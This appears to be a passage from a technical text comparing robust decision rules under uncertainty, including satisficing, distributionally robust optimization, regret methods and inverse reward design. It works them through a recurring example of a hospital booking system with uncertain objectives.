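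To apply it to the booking system, we can treat the three columns of scores as a quiet season, a season of rebookings and a surge, as we did for maximin. Each assignment of probabilities to the three seasons is a point in a triangle, and each plan's share is the fraction of the triangle's area where that plan has the highest expected score. The table also shows how often each plan's expected score reaches a fixed threshold.

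| Plan | Best expected score | Expected score at least 45 | Expected score at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, aggressive | 7% | 17% | 14% |
| B, moderate | 53% | 69% | 55% |
| C, current practice | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| N, do nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The domain criterion picks B. But someone who assigns probabilities to the possible probability assignments can average those assignments into a single probability for each season. Savage used this point to argue against second-order probabilities. With equal weight on every point in the triangle, each season has a probability of one third. The hospital could then maximize expected value and would still choose B, but it would no longer be deeply uncertain. Mogensen and Thorstad find it implausible to reject precise probabilities for the states and then accept them for the probability assignments.

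They offer a possible answer. A probability measure is defined over possibilities of which exactly one is true. Some philosophers hold that the right response to incomplete evidence is an imprecise opinion, represented by a set of distributions. If no single distribution in the set is the correct one, a measure of how much of the set favors B isn't a probability. The 53 percent figure then describes how broad B's support is, not how likely B is to be the best choice.

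Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this answer is. Researchers at RAND often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that one distribution is correct and nobody knows which. The answer also fails when analysts count futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen. Counting futures equally looks very much like giving them equal probabilities, and the count would depend on how a search algorithm selected the futures.

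The same difficulty arises when the doubt is about the objective. If the hospital's designers want something specific, at most one of U1, U2 and U3 is exactly right, and counting how many of them a plan satisfies amounts to treating them as equally probable. The answer works better in public planning, where different groups may hold different measures of value and none has to be the correct one.

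### Why satisfice?

Starr's criterion ranks acts by how often each is best, so it is robust without satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask why anyone should rank them by how often each is good enough.

Herbert Simon's reasons for satisficing don't directly apply to Robust Decision Making, in which analysts compare policies side by side. Simon described someone who saves effort by examining options one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one. A second tradition, from the philosopher Michael Slote, lets a person choose a satisfactory option even when a better one is available without any sacrifice. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this implication by treating robust satisficing as a requirement on options. Other considerations can then rule out options that meet it but are worse in every respect.

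Their own answer comes from voting theory. They treat each probability distribution as a voter. Starr's criterion works like plurality voting, where each voter names one favorite. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, where each voter approves every acceptable option and the option with the most approvals wins.

Plurality voting is vulnerable to vote-splitting. In their example, 60 percent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions and its supporters divide evenly, the tax alone wins with 40 percent against 30 percent for each version. Approval voting avoids this problem because most people who approve of one version would presumably approve of the other.

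The domain criterion has the same problem in the booking system. Suppose a manager replaces plan B with two almost identical versions. One scores 0.1 higher than B in a quiet season and 0.2 lower in a surge, and the other does the reverse. Each version is best under about 26 or 27 percent of the probability assignments, so C wins because it is best under 40 percent. With a fixed threshold of 50 instead, both versions still pass in about 55 percent of cases and C still loses.

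This protection requires a fixed threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad appeal to the economist Amartya Sen's condition that an option chosen from a menu must still be chosen when other options are removed. Approval voting satisfies this condition if what counts as acceptable doesn't depend on the menu. RAND's usual standard of small regret depends on the menu, so it can produce the kind of reversal that plan D caused under minimax regret.

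Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding reversals matters more. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe, because every policy would have zero regret if runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it.

With a fixed threshold, as with the critical level in info-gap theory, a small change in a number that is hard to defend can decide the choice. Plan C's expected score is always between 45 and 50, so C passes in every case at a threshold of 45 and in practically none at 50. At 50, the rule treats a score of 49.9 as a complete failure.

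Vote-splitting also isn't a reason to prefer satisficing over every form of optimizing. One optimizing rule compares plans in pairs and picks the one that beats each of the others under more than half of the probability assignments. In the original menu, B beats C in 60 percent of cases and A in 93 percent. After the manager divides B into two versions, the one that does better in a surge beats the other in two thirds of cases and C in about 60 percent. A version of B therefore still wins, without the hospital setting a threshold. Pairwise voting doesn't always produce a winner, but Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that methods without a threshold are the most serious obstacle to their argument.

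In *General-Purpose Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* (2025), Thorstad defends a less ambitious interpretation of Robust Decision Making, as a practical heuristic for institutions rather than a definition of what makes a decision right. One of his examples is a project to decide how high London's flood defenses on the Thames should be to last until 2100, even though climate models can't reliably predict local water levels. The method suits institutions because they can carry out long analyses, have to deliberate collectively, and need to explain their decisions to others.

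On this interpretation, the voting argument matters less and the method's track record, which is thin so far, matters more. Mogensen and Thorstad note that these tools are too new for anyone to have observed the long-run results of decisions made with them, and that existing studies mostly examine how people use and perceive the tools.

### When the estimate is the wrong kind of objective

The locality objection is especially strong when the estimate at the center of the sets is a proxy objective that leaves something out. Suppose the hospital's designers have never thought of U2 or U3. They allow every score under U1 to be wrong by up to a fraction α, as Regan and colleagues did with the utilities in the rhino example. The worst-case scores are then 100(1 − α) for plan A, 70(1 − α) for B and 50(1 − α) for C.

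At a critical level of 45, A has a robustness of 0.55, B has 0.36 and C has 0.10. A is the most robust plan at every critical level between 0 and 100, so the rule always recommends the plan that maximizes U1.

These sets grow without limit, and every set from α = 3 onward contains U3, under which A scores −200. Ben-Haim's reply that the sets are unbounded is therefore correct in this case, but that doesn't protect the hospital. None of the three plans guarantees 45 once α passes 0.55, so nothing that enters the sets at α = 3 can affect the ranking.

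If U1 included the right considerations but had slightly wrong numbers, a percentage error might describe the doubt well. But an objective that ignores missed urgent cases is wrong by 300 percent for plan A and by only 10 percent for plan C. Sets that allow the same percentage error for every plan can't reflect this difference, however large they become. The mixtures of U1, U2 and U3 did reflect it, but only because someone had already thought of rebookings and missed urgent cases.

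The hospital may be able to do better without knowing what U1 omits, because it has reason to trust the score of its current practice most. Suppose it allows errors of up to 5α points for C, 30α for B and 150α for A. At a critical level of 45, the robustness values become 1 for C, 0.83 for B and 0.37 for A, and the hospital keeps current practice. The exact error sizes are guesses, but the hospital can justify their order by its experience with each plan.

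## Distributionally robust optimization and its guarantees

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts with an estimated probability distribution and assumes that its error is within a set limit. It then picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value within that limit. Unlike info-gap theory, DRO requires the analyst to set the limit in advance. With suitable data, the analyst can choose a limit that guarantees, with a known probability, that the option's true expected value is at least its worst-case value.

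### The worst case over nearby distributions

Let u(a, s) be the value of plan a in state s, and let 𝒫 be the ambiguity set, which contains every distribution the decision-maker wants protection against. DRO picks the plan with the highest value of

min over p in 𝒫 of Eₚ[u(a, s)].

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the theoretical basis of this rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility. Both use the same formula, but DRO usually builds the set of priors around a nominal model.

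In the booking system, let the states be the three candidate objectives and let the nominal model be the prior weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The ambiguity set contains all the weights that the hospital can reach by moving a total of at most ε from some objectives to others. For plans A, B and C, the worst move takes weight from U1 and gives it to U3. As long as ε is at most 0.90, the worst-case scores are

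A: 89.2 − 300ε, B: 68.2 − 50ε, C: 49.9 − 5ε.

| Weight moved, ε | A, aggressive | B, moderate | C, current practice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2 | 68.2 | 49.9 | A |
| 0.04 | 77.2 | 66.2 | 49.7 | A |
| 0.084 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 49.5 | A and B tie |
| 0.2 | 29.2 | 58.2 | 48.9 | B |
| 0.407 | −32.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 | B and C tie |
| 0.6 | −90.8 | 38.2 | 46.9 | C |

The hospital picks A up to an ε of 0.084, B up to about 0.41 and C beyond that. Moving 0.084 of the weight to U3 raises U3's weight to 0.104, the same weight at which simple averaging switches from A to B. The hospital therefore still has to judge how high U3's weight could be.

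### Building the ambiguity set

The earliest ambiguity sets contained every distribution with a given mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues credit this approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a seller who must order stock without knowing the full distribution of demand. Suppose each item costs 2 and sells for 10, and demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Scarf's rule orders 122.5 items and guarantees an expected profit of 680. A seller who assumed a normal distribution would order about 125, so robustness barely changes the decision here.

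Under the worst distribution for Scarf's order, demand is 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2. Real demand is unlikely to take only two values, and a seller with years of sales records could rule this distribution out. Sets based on moments (quantities such as the mean and variance) always include many such implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share the same moments. Even with enough data to know the moments exactly, the set would still contain more than one distribution.

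Newer methods therefore use all the distributions within some radius of a nominal model, which is usually the distribution of the observed data. Some measure the radius with a divergence such as KL or chi-squared. These divergences are infinite if a distribution gives any probability to an outcome that the nominal model rules out, so the set contains only distributions that reweight the outcomes the nominal model allows. For example, no distribution in a KL set around the hospital's prior weights gives any weight to an objective the designers left out.

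Another way is to use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another, where each movement counts as the probability moved times the distance. Moving a probability of 0.1 from a demand of 100 to a demand of 120 adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the total. A Wasserstein set can include outcomes that never appeared in the data. The hospital's set is a simple example, with a distance of 1 between any two objectives. Someone still has to specify the possible outcomes and the distances between them, which is easy for levels of demand but much harder for objectives that nobody has thought of.

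### Duality and regularization

Finding the worst distribution looks like a hard problem, because a distribution over a continuous quantity involves infinitely many unknowns. Duality replaces most of them with a price. Suppose an adversary pays λ for each unit of probability moved over a unit of distance. The adversary can then treat every outcome separately, moving it wherever the resulting value plus the moving cost is lowest. If q is the nominal model and r is the radius, the worst-case value is

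max over λ ≥ 0 of { Σᵢ qᵢ × min over j of [u(a, j) + λd(i, j)] − λr }.

Any dual multiplier gives a lower bound on the worst-case value, and under mild conditions the best multiplier gives the exact value. For plan A with ε = 0.2, multipliers of 200, 300 and 400 give bounds of −44, 29.2 and 9.2, and the bound at 300 equals the exact value in the table. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) shows that problems of this kind with a discrete nominal model can be rewritten as finite convex problems in two ways. One finds the worst distribution, and the other lets an optimizer search for the best decision while it computes the worst-case value.

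Duality also shows why DRO often amounts to adding a regularizer, a penalty that discourages extreme solutions. Consider a linear prediction of y from features z, with coefficients x and an absolute error of |y − z·x|. Moving the features by one unit changes the error by at most ‖x‖, the length of the coefficient vector. If the features can move by an average distance of r, the worst-case average error is

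average error on the data + r‖x‖.

An analyst who uses DRO here is therefore penalizing large coefficients, as statisticians have long done for other reasons.

Chi-squared sets lead to a different regularizer. For small enough radii, the worst-case value is the nominal average minus √r times the standard deviation. Under the hospital's prior weights, the standard deviations are 44.4 for A, 7.4 for B and 0.7 for C. The hospital picks A when √r is below 0.57, B when it is between 0.57 and about 2.7, and C above that, as long as the formula still applies. Plan A loses its lead because its score varies so much between objectives.

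Sometimes the regularizer has no effect on the decision. In the seller's problem, each unit of unmet demand costs 8 in lost profit and each unsold item costs 2. If demand can be arbitrarily high, a Wasserstein set adds 8r to the expected loss whatever the seller orders, so it does not change the best order. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) warns that the Wasserstein distance may suit inventory problems poorly, and that a decision can be robust by one measure but not by another. Choosing a set therefore requires judging which errors are likely.

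### Guarantees from a finite sample

Suppose an analyst builds an ambiguity set from N independent observations of the true distribution P\*. Kuhn and colleagues state the basic guarantee for losses, and for values it reads as follows. If the set contains P\* with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_P\*[u(a, s)] ≥ min over p in 𝒫 of Eₚ[u(a, s)] for every plan a.

The proof takes one step, because the minimum over a set can't be higher than the value at any of its members. The probability is over the draw of the data. The bound holds for all plans at once, including the one DRO picks, so the optimizer's curse doesn't undermine it even though the analyst chose that plan for its high worst-case value.

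The booking table can illustrate the guarantee if its three columns represent kinds of week instead of objectives. The hospital has records of 100 independent weeks, of which 90 were quiet, 8 had many rebookings and 2 had a surge of urgent cases. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 95 percent confidence, the observed shares are within ε = √(ln 120/(2N)) of the true probabilities, where N is the number of weeks. For 100 weeks, ε is 0.155, so the hospital picks B and can count on an average score of at least 60.5. With 1,000 weeks and the same shares, ε falls to 0.049, and the hospital picks A with a guaranteed average of at least 74.5.

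The hospital can't set ε this way when the columns are rival objectives. Its designers have one true objective and no series of past objectives from which to estimate the weights. The inequality between the true average and the worst case still holds if the right weights are in the set, but booking data can't establish how likely that is. The designers therefore have to choose ε by judgment, as they chose the prior weights whose errors it is supposed to protect against.

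Even with suitable data, the required radius can be large. For a Wasserstein set around N samples of d-dimensional data, the radius that ensures coverage shrinks like N^(−1/d) if d is above 2 and extreme values are rare enough. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times in ten dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues call this curse of dimensionality fundamental for sets that must contain the whole true distribution. Analysts can avoid it in some problems, such as linear prediction, where only one combination of the variables matters and the radius can shrink like 1/√N.

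A set can also be useful without containing the true distribution. A divergence set around a finite sample never contains a continuous distribution, but a radius proportional to 1/N can still give valid confidence bounds in large samples. With a chi-squared radius of 3.84/N, the worst-case average is the lower end of the usual 95 percent confidence interval, the sample average minus 1.96 standard errors.

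Analysts often choose the radius by testing several values on held-out data, which can lead to a radius too small for the theoretical guarantee to apply. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) applies ordinary robust optimization to the problem of picking items from a list of 50 at the lowest cost when the costs are uncertain. The radii that best balanced average and worst-case costs were so small that their sets contained none of the training or test scenarios. The method still performed well, even though the guarantee covered none of the test cases. This suggests that the benefit in such problems comes from the regularizer rather than the guarantee.

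### Penalizing distance from the nominal model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted ideas from robust control engineering to economic policy. One version of their approach replaces the radius with a penalty and values a plan at

V(a) = min over p of { Eₚ[u(a, s)] + θ × KL(p, q) }.

A high θ expresses confidence in the nominal model q, because it makes distant distributions expensive for the adversary. Economists call preferences of this form multiplier preferences, since θ plays the same role as the price λ in the dual problem. The minimum has a simple solution,

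V(a) = −θ log E_q[exp(−u(a, s)/θ)],

and the worst distribution gives each state a probability proportional to q(s) × exp(−u(a, s)/θ). Bad states gain weight and good ones lose it.

With the hospital's prior weights, this rule picks A when θ is above about 111, B when it is between about 8 and 111, and C below that. At θ = 100, A is worth 63.0, B 67.9 and C 49.9. The values of θ mean little by themselves, and it is hard to see how the hospital would choose between 100 and 120 without looking at which plan each one leads to.

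Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci extend this approach to several nominal models. Their rule penalizes distance from a list of models Q, and it reduces to the formula above if Q has one member and the penalty is θ × KL. At θ = 200, the hospital picks A if its only model is the original set of weights. Adding a second model with weights of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 lowers A's value from 81.4 to 35.1 and B's from 68.1 to 63.4, so the hospital switches to B.

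Christopher Sims objected in 2001 that a decision-maker who follows such a rule acts as if she held the worst-case beliefs, which may be unreasonable. In the booking system at θ = 100, the worst distribution for plan A gives U3 a weight of 28 percent. If A scored −500 under U3 instead of −200, that weight would rise to 89 percent, even though U3 would be no more likely.

This objection applies to DRO in general and to Wald's maximin. It is less serious if the ambiguity set contains only distributions that the evidence allows, because the worst distribution is then at least a reasonable belief. A penalty has no such cutoff, so someone using it should calculate the implied weights and check whether they are believable. A hospital that finds a 28 percent weight on U3 implausible should raise θ.

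### Fixing a target instead of a radius

Most people find it hard to say how far apart two distributions might be, but they may know what result they need. Long, Sim and Zhou therefore developed a version of robust satisficing in which the decision-maker sets a target. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, describe the rule in terms of losses. In terms of values, it picks the plan with the smallest k ≥ 0 for which

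Eₚ[u(a, s)] ≥ τ − k × d(p, q) for every distribution p.

Here τ is the target and d is the true distribution's distance from the nominal model q. The fragility k limits how quickly the expected value can fall below τ as the true distribution moves away from q. Because d is zero at q, a plan qualifies only if its expected value under q reaches τ.

The table gives the fragility of each plan in the booking system, with distance measured by the weight moved.

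| Target | A, aggressive | B, moderate | C, current practice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 290 | misses target | misses target | A |
| 60 | 268 | 41 | misses target | B |
| 45 | 251 | 26 | 0 | C |

With a target of 60, B's expected score is at least 60 − 41ε for any misplaced weight ε. As with info-gap's critical level, a demanding target leads to the most dangerous plan.

The two satisficing rules can still disagree, because info-gap considers only the ε at which a plan first falls short, while fragility also takes into account how badly it fails beyond that point. Suppose the hospital needs a score of 66, and info-gap sets also start from the prior weights. Plan A tolerates an ε of 0.077 before it falls short and plan B only 0.044, so info-gap selects A. But A has a fragility of 274 and B has 48, so the target-based rule selects B.

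This largely answers Sniedovich's locality objection, because distant possibilities now affect the choice, but it also means that a single remote one can change the decision. Suppose a fourth objective, under which B scores −10,000 and A and C score as they do under U3, becomes possible only when ε is above 0.5. If the hospital needs a score of 60, info-gap still picks B, because B first falls short at an ε of 0.164 and A at 0.097. The target-based rule switches to A, because B's fragility rises to about 10,000. Someone therefore has to decide which remote possibilities to include.

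### What the statistical results show

Li, Xu and Zhan give the first statistical guarantees for the target-based rule. They set the target a fixed percentage above the lowest average loss achievable on the sample. In large samples, the expected loss of the rule's choice then lies between that lowest loss and the target. For example, if the lowest loss is 100 and the target is 10 percent higher, the expected loss will be between 100 and 110. They also show that fragility never exceeds the greatest rate at which the loss can change with the data.

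Li, Xu and Zhan used simulations to compare the target-based rule with ordinary regression, which minimizes the average error on the sample. With ten features, the rule did better in small samples, and its advantage shrank as the sample grew. In a second test, the coefficients linking features to outcomes changed after training. The two methods performed about equally for small changes, but the rule was almost always better for large ones. However, the true coefficients always moved toward zero, and the rule favors small coefficients. Li, Xu and Zhan acknowledge that they chose this kind of change for that reason, so the test provides little evidence about changes in other directions.

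They also found that the target was easier to tune than DRO's radius. The two methods had similar best results, but settings within 15 percent of the best one could raise the squared error to 0.30 for DRO and only 0.125 for the target-based rule. In this regression problem, the two rules offer the same set of solutions, because every target has a matching radius that gives the same coefficients. The target's advantage therefore comes from the scale on which the analyst sets the level of protection.

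The 2024 bounds get worse as the allowance above the lowest loss grows, so they can't show when more robustness helps. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive bounds that can, and that also avoid the slow N^(−1/d) rate. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between the distribution that produced the data and the one the decision will face, and let L be the greatest rate at which the loss can change with the data. Apart from sampling error and a term common to all methods, the bounds on excess loss are:

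| Method | Part due to the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | L × D | none |
| DRO with radius r | L × the part of the shift beyond r | the most that a shift of size r can add to the loss of the original best decision |
| Target-based rule | fragility × D | the allowance above the lowest loss |

DRO reduces the distance that counts in the bound, and the target-based rule reduces the loss added per unit of distance. Reducing one part doesn't ensure a lower total, as an example in the paper shows. A decision-maker picks x between 0 and 1 and loses |1 − xz|, where z was always 1 in the data. With no protection, she picks x = 1, and DRO with any radius below 1 picks the same. The target-based rule with an allowance of 0.6 picks x = 0.4. If z turns out to be 3, she loses 2 under the first two methods and 0.2 under the target-based rule. If z stays at 1, she loses nothing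 under the first two and 0.6 under the third. In this example, the DRO bound is never lower than the bound for no protection.

The comparison between the two robust methods depends on what the decision-maker knows about the shift. If she knows its size but not its direction, DRO has the lower bound, because she can set the radius to exactly that size. If she knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, the target-based rule has the lower bound. If her estimate of the size is right or too high, neither bound is lower in general. These results compare upper bounds, so they don't prove that one method will do better in a particular case.

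Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated supply network where demand rose after the training period. The target-based rule had lower costs than DRO when early ordering was cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as early ordering became more expensive, and DRO eventually had lower costs when the planner had overestimated the rise.

### When a satisficing choice is never the robust one

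Kurtz and van Parys show that the target-based (satisficing) rule often recommends nothing that DRO would not. If the set of options and the set of possible parameters are convex, and the cost is convex in the decision and concave in the parameter, then under some further technical conditions at least one satisficing solution is also the robust solution for some radius.

Their first counterexample has only three options, so the set of options isn't convex. When the prediction is wrong by at most γ, the worst-case costs are 2γ, 1 + γ and about 0.5 + 1.77γ. The first option is best for γ up to 1 and the second for larger γ, so the third is never robustly optimal. But if the target cost is 0.5, the second option misses it even when the prediction is right, because it costs 1. The satisficing rule picks the third option over the first because its cost rises more slowly with γ.

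In the booking system, the target-based rule can also pick a plan that DRO never picks. Suppose a manager proposes plan E, which scores 74 under U1, 60 under U2 and −26 under U3. Its worst-case score is 70.9 − 100ε, which is below A's for any ε up to 0.09 and below B's for any ε above 0.054, so DRO never picks E. With a target of 70, though, B and C don't qualify, and E's fragility of 99 is much lower than A's 279, so the target-based rule picks E.

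If the hospital can randomize, its set of options becomes convex, and E is then worse than a mixture of A and B. Choosing A with probability 0.086 and B otherwise gives the same nominal score as E, 70, but a fragility of only 71. This mixture is robustly optimal at ε = 0.084, where A and B tie.

In Kurtz and van Parys's other counterexample, the options are convex but several of them tie. The decision-maker picks x between 0 and 2, and the worst-case cost is (x − 1)² + γ. The best choice is x = 1 at every radius. With a target of 0.25, every x from 0.5 to 1.5 has the same fragility, so the rule ranks x = 1.5 equal to x = 1, although it costs 0.25 more in every case. Someone who uses a target therefore needs a way to break ties, such as choosing the option with the lowest estimated cost.

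### Controlling regret at every radius

Kurtz and van Parys developed their own method for predictions that are usually accurate but have no useful error bound, such as those of many machine learning models. A radius based on typical errors may be far too small, and one that covers every possible error may be too large to give a meaningful guarantee. They therefore compare each decision with the best robust decision at every radius. In terms of values, the adversarial regret of plan a at radius r is

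A(a, r) = max over b of v(b, r) − v(a, r),

where v(a, r) is a's worst-case value at that radius. Globalized adversarial regret optimization, or GARO, picks the plan with the smallest α for which A(a, r) ≤ α × φ(r) at every radius under consideration. The function φ sets how much regret is acceptable as the error grows, and φ = 1 treats every radius alike.

In the booking system, suppose ε can range from 0 to 0.98, the value needed to put all the weight on U3. With φ = 1, the greatest adversarial regret is 245 for A, 25 for B, 39.3 for C and 89.2 for doing nothing. GARO therefore picks B without the hospital having to choose a value for ε. For any ε in this range, B's worst-case score is within 25 points of the best available. Choosing C at random about 9 percent of the time lowers this limit slightly, to 22.7.

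Savage's minimax regret also picks B here, but it measures regret against the best plan for the actual state, including states that turn out well. Kurtz and van Parys argue that this can make a decision too optimistic. In their example, a planner has to place a hub for customers whose locations are uncertain, and the loss is the squared distance to each customer. The location with the smallest maximum regret had a higher worst-case loss at every radius than the location based on the prediction alone. GARO can't produce a decision whose adversarial regret is higher than another's at every radius, because the other decision would then have a smaller α.

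In their experiments on choosing among 50 items, Kurtz and van Parys averaged results over 25 combinations of problems and training data. With normally distributed costs, most versions of GARO achieved a better balance between average and worst-case costs than ordinary robust optimization or minimax regret. The target-based rule came close but was sensitive to the choice of target. With heavy-tailed costs, the versions of GARO that allowed more regret at large errors had some of the lowest average costs but higher worst-case costs than most other methods. The version that treated all errors alike had nearly the lowest worst-case cost. Choosing φ therefore requires some of the same judgment as choosing a radius.

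GARO also doesn't guarantee a small α. If customers in the hub problem can be any distance away, no location keeps the regret within a fixed limit at every radius, and the planner has to accept a limit that grows with the error. A large α is still useful to know, because it means that no single choice is close to the best robust one at every level of error.

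## Applying worst-case rules to a set of utility functions

Info-gap robust satisficing and distributionally robust optimization could both use the booking table when its columns stood for rival objectives. Maximin and minimax regret can use it in the same way if the hospital treats the unknown utility function as one more fact about the world. Let 𝒰 be the set of candidate utility functions. A state is now a pair (s, u), made up of an ordinary state s and a candidate u, and plan a has the value u(f(a, s)) in it. If the hospital knows the probabilities of the ordinary states, it can average over them:

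V(a, u) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(a, s)).

These averages are the entries in the booking table. Both rules can then compare the plans across candidate utility functions as they did across seasons, and because the numbers are the same, maximin again picks C and minimax regret picks B. The step is formally sound, but it loses the common scale. One utility function scored every season, so a point meant the same in each column, while rival utility functions have no common scale unless somebody supplies one. Also, as with the radius in distributionally robust optimization, no sample of past objectives can show how large to make the set.

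### Zero points and units

A utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so adding 250 to every score under U3, or dividing every score by 10, does not change which plans or gambles U3 favors. Either change can still alter what a worst-case rule recommends. The last column of the table averages the three functions using the weights the system reached after its designers rejected plan A (0.517, 0.276 and 0.207).

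| Change to the scores | Maximin | Minimax regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | B | B |
| Add 250 to U3 | B | B | B |
| Divide U3 by 10 | C | A | A |
| Rescale each function to run from 0 to 1 | B | B | B |

After the addition, every plan scores at least 50 under U3, so the lowest scores for B (60) and C (50) now come from the other columns. After the division, plan A's regret under U3 falls from 245 to 24.5, which is less than B's regret of 30 under U1. Minimax regret then selects plan A, the most dangerous plan, because U3 is written in larger units. Averaging has the same weakness, so both rules need the utility functions to share a common unit. Maximin needs a common unit and a common zero point.

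In the last row, the worst available plan scores 0 under each function and the best scores 1. Maximin and minimax regret then always agree, because the best score is the same in every column. But a plan's scores now depend on which other plans are available. If the hospital drops plan A, which neither rule would choose, B's lowest rescaled score falls from 0.70 to 0.44 and C's rises from 0.50 to 0.71, so both rules switch from B to C. Rescaling also gives every function the same range, even if the worst plan is a disaster under one function and a minor inconvenience under another.

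### Building the set from a person's choices

Preference robust optimization is a method for people who can't state their utility function exactly. Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage proposed a model of this kind in 2015. *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions* (Haskell, Huang and Xu, 2018) describes how it works. The analyst asks the person to compare pairs of options and may also assume general properties, such as a dislike of risk. Every utility function that fits the answers and assumptions goes into a set. The model then picks the option with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set.

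Suppose an investor can take $40 for certain or a 60 percent chance of $100. The analyst sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, so the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6. If he knows only that she prefers more money to less, u(40) could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The worst-case rule uses 0 and picks the gamble. If she says she prefers the $40 to a 50 percent chance of $100, u(40) must be at least 0.5, and the rule still picks the gamble. If she also prefers the $40 to a 70 percent chance of $100, u(40) must be at least 0.7, and the rule switches to the $40.

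After her first answer, the rule picks the gamble even though most of the remaining values of u(40) favor the $40. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, try to reduce this excessive caution by choosing questions that cut through the middle of the set, so that either answer removes a large part of it. They also use the center of the set as a nominal estimate and limit how far the worst case may depart from it. In a simplified version of the investor's problem, the center is 0.75. The rule then picks the $40 if the worst case may move less than 60 percent of the way from there to the lower limit of 0.5.

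In this example everyone agrees that $0 is the worst result and $100 the best, so 0 and 1 are natural scores for them, but the choice of anchors still matters. If the analyst had set u(0) = 0 and u(40) = 1, the first answer would have placed u(100) between 1 and 2. The gamble would then be worth as little as 0.6, against 1 for the $40, and the rule would have picked the $40. In the booking system, even the worst plan differs between candidates, because U1 ranks A first and U3 ranks it last.

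Haskell and colleagues remove the dependence on the zero point by scoring each option on its smallest advantage over a benchmark option y,

min over u in 𝒰 of { V(a, u) − V(y, u) }.

A constant added to u cancels out. But the benchmark always scores 0, so another option replaces it only if that option is better under every candidate. B scores −25 against C, and C scores −20 against B, so the hospital keeps whichever of the two is the benchmark. Minimax regret avoids favoring one plan in this way because it compares each plan with the best plan under each candidate.

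### Imprecise rewards and useful questions

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to agents that make a series of decisions. The user gives only an upper and a lower bound for the reward of each action in each state. Let r list the rewards, and let f list how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is then r · f, and its greatest regret is

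max over r in ℛ and g of { r · g − r · f },

where ℛ contains every reward function within the bounds and g ranges over the frequencies of all policies. If this maximum is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ under any reward function in ℛ. An average over a prior gives no such bound.

They use the calculation mainly to decide what to ask the user. Each question is whether a particular reward is above the middle of its range. Their most effective strategy prioritizes questions about rewards that have a wide range and are received often, either under the current policy or under the rival policy against which its regret is greatest. They tested it on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, it found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions, while about 68 percent of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. Always halving the widest range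 left only about 16 percent of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly.

The same thing happens in the booking system. Asking the designers whether plan A is worth at least 70 would be much more useful than asking what doing nothing is worth, which is 0 under every candidate utility function. If they say yes, only U1 remains and the hospital can choose A with no regret. If they say no, U2 and U3 remain, and the hospital can choose C with a maximum regret of 10.

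In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the simulated user always answered correctly and the true reward always lay within the initial bounds. The bounds also put every candidate reward function on one numerical scale. These conditions are considerably easier than those facing a designer who has unknowingly left something out of the objective.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits the design

Inverse reward design treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about the one she wants, so it needs no further answers from her. In the experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and plans for the worst case among them. The test grids contain lava, while the training maps had only dirt, grass and a target.

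A robot that took the designer's reward literally entered lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. The second robot still did better when neither could detect lava directly and each had only 50 raw measurements per cell. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier for dirt, grass and target. The literal robot went wrong when the classifier labeled lava as a target, while the robot that used inverse reward design faced a harder inference because it had to reason from terrain the classifier had already labeled. The designer in these experiments was simulated, so they don't show how well the model describes the mistakes people make.

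The robot's behavior depended on how it calculated the worst case. Suppose a path crosses two cells, one worth 1 under the first candidate utility function and −1 under the second, and the other worth −1 and 1. If the robot must use one candidate for the whole path, the worst total is 0. If it can use a different candidate for each cell, the worst total is −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the more pessimistic method much more reliable, and they suspect this is because their sample of utility functions was small. Taking the worst case for each cell requires only that each type of terrain be penalized by at least one sampled function, while taking it for the whole path requires a single function that penalizes every type.

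The choice of zero point also made a large difference. The experiments compared setting it at the robot's starting position, at average behavior in training, and at a level that reflects how much reward each candidate makes available. Average behavior in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and a safe, familiar route usually existed. A robot that plans this way will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

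### Worst-case value and worst-case regret in language models

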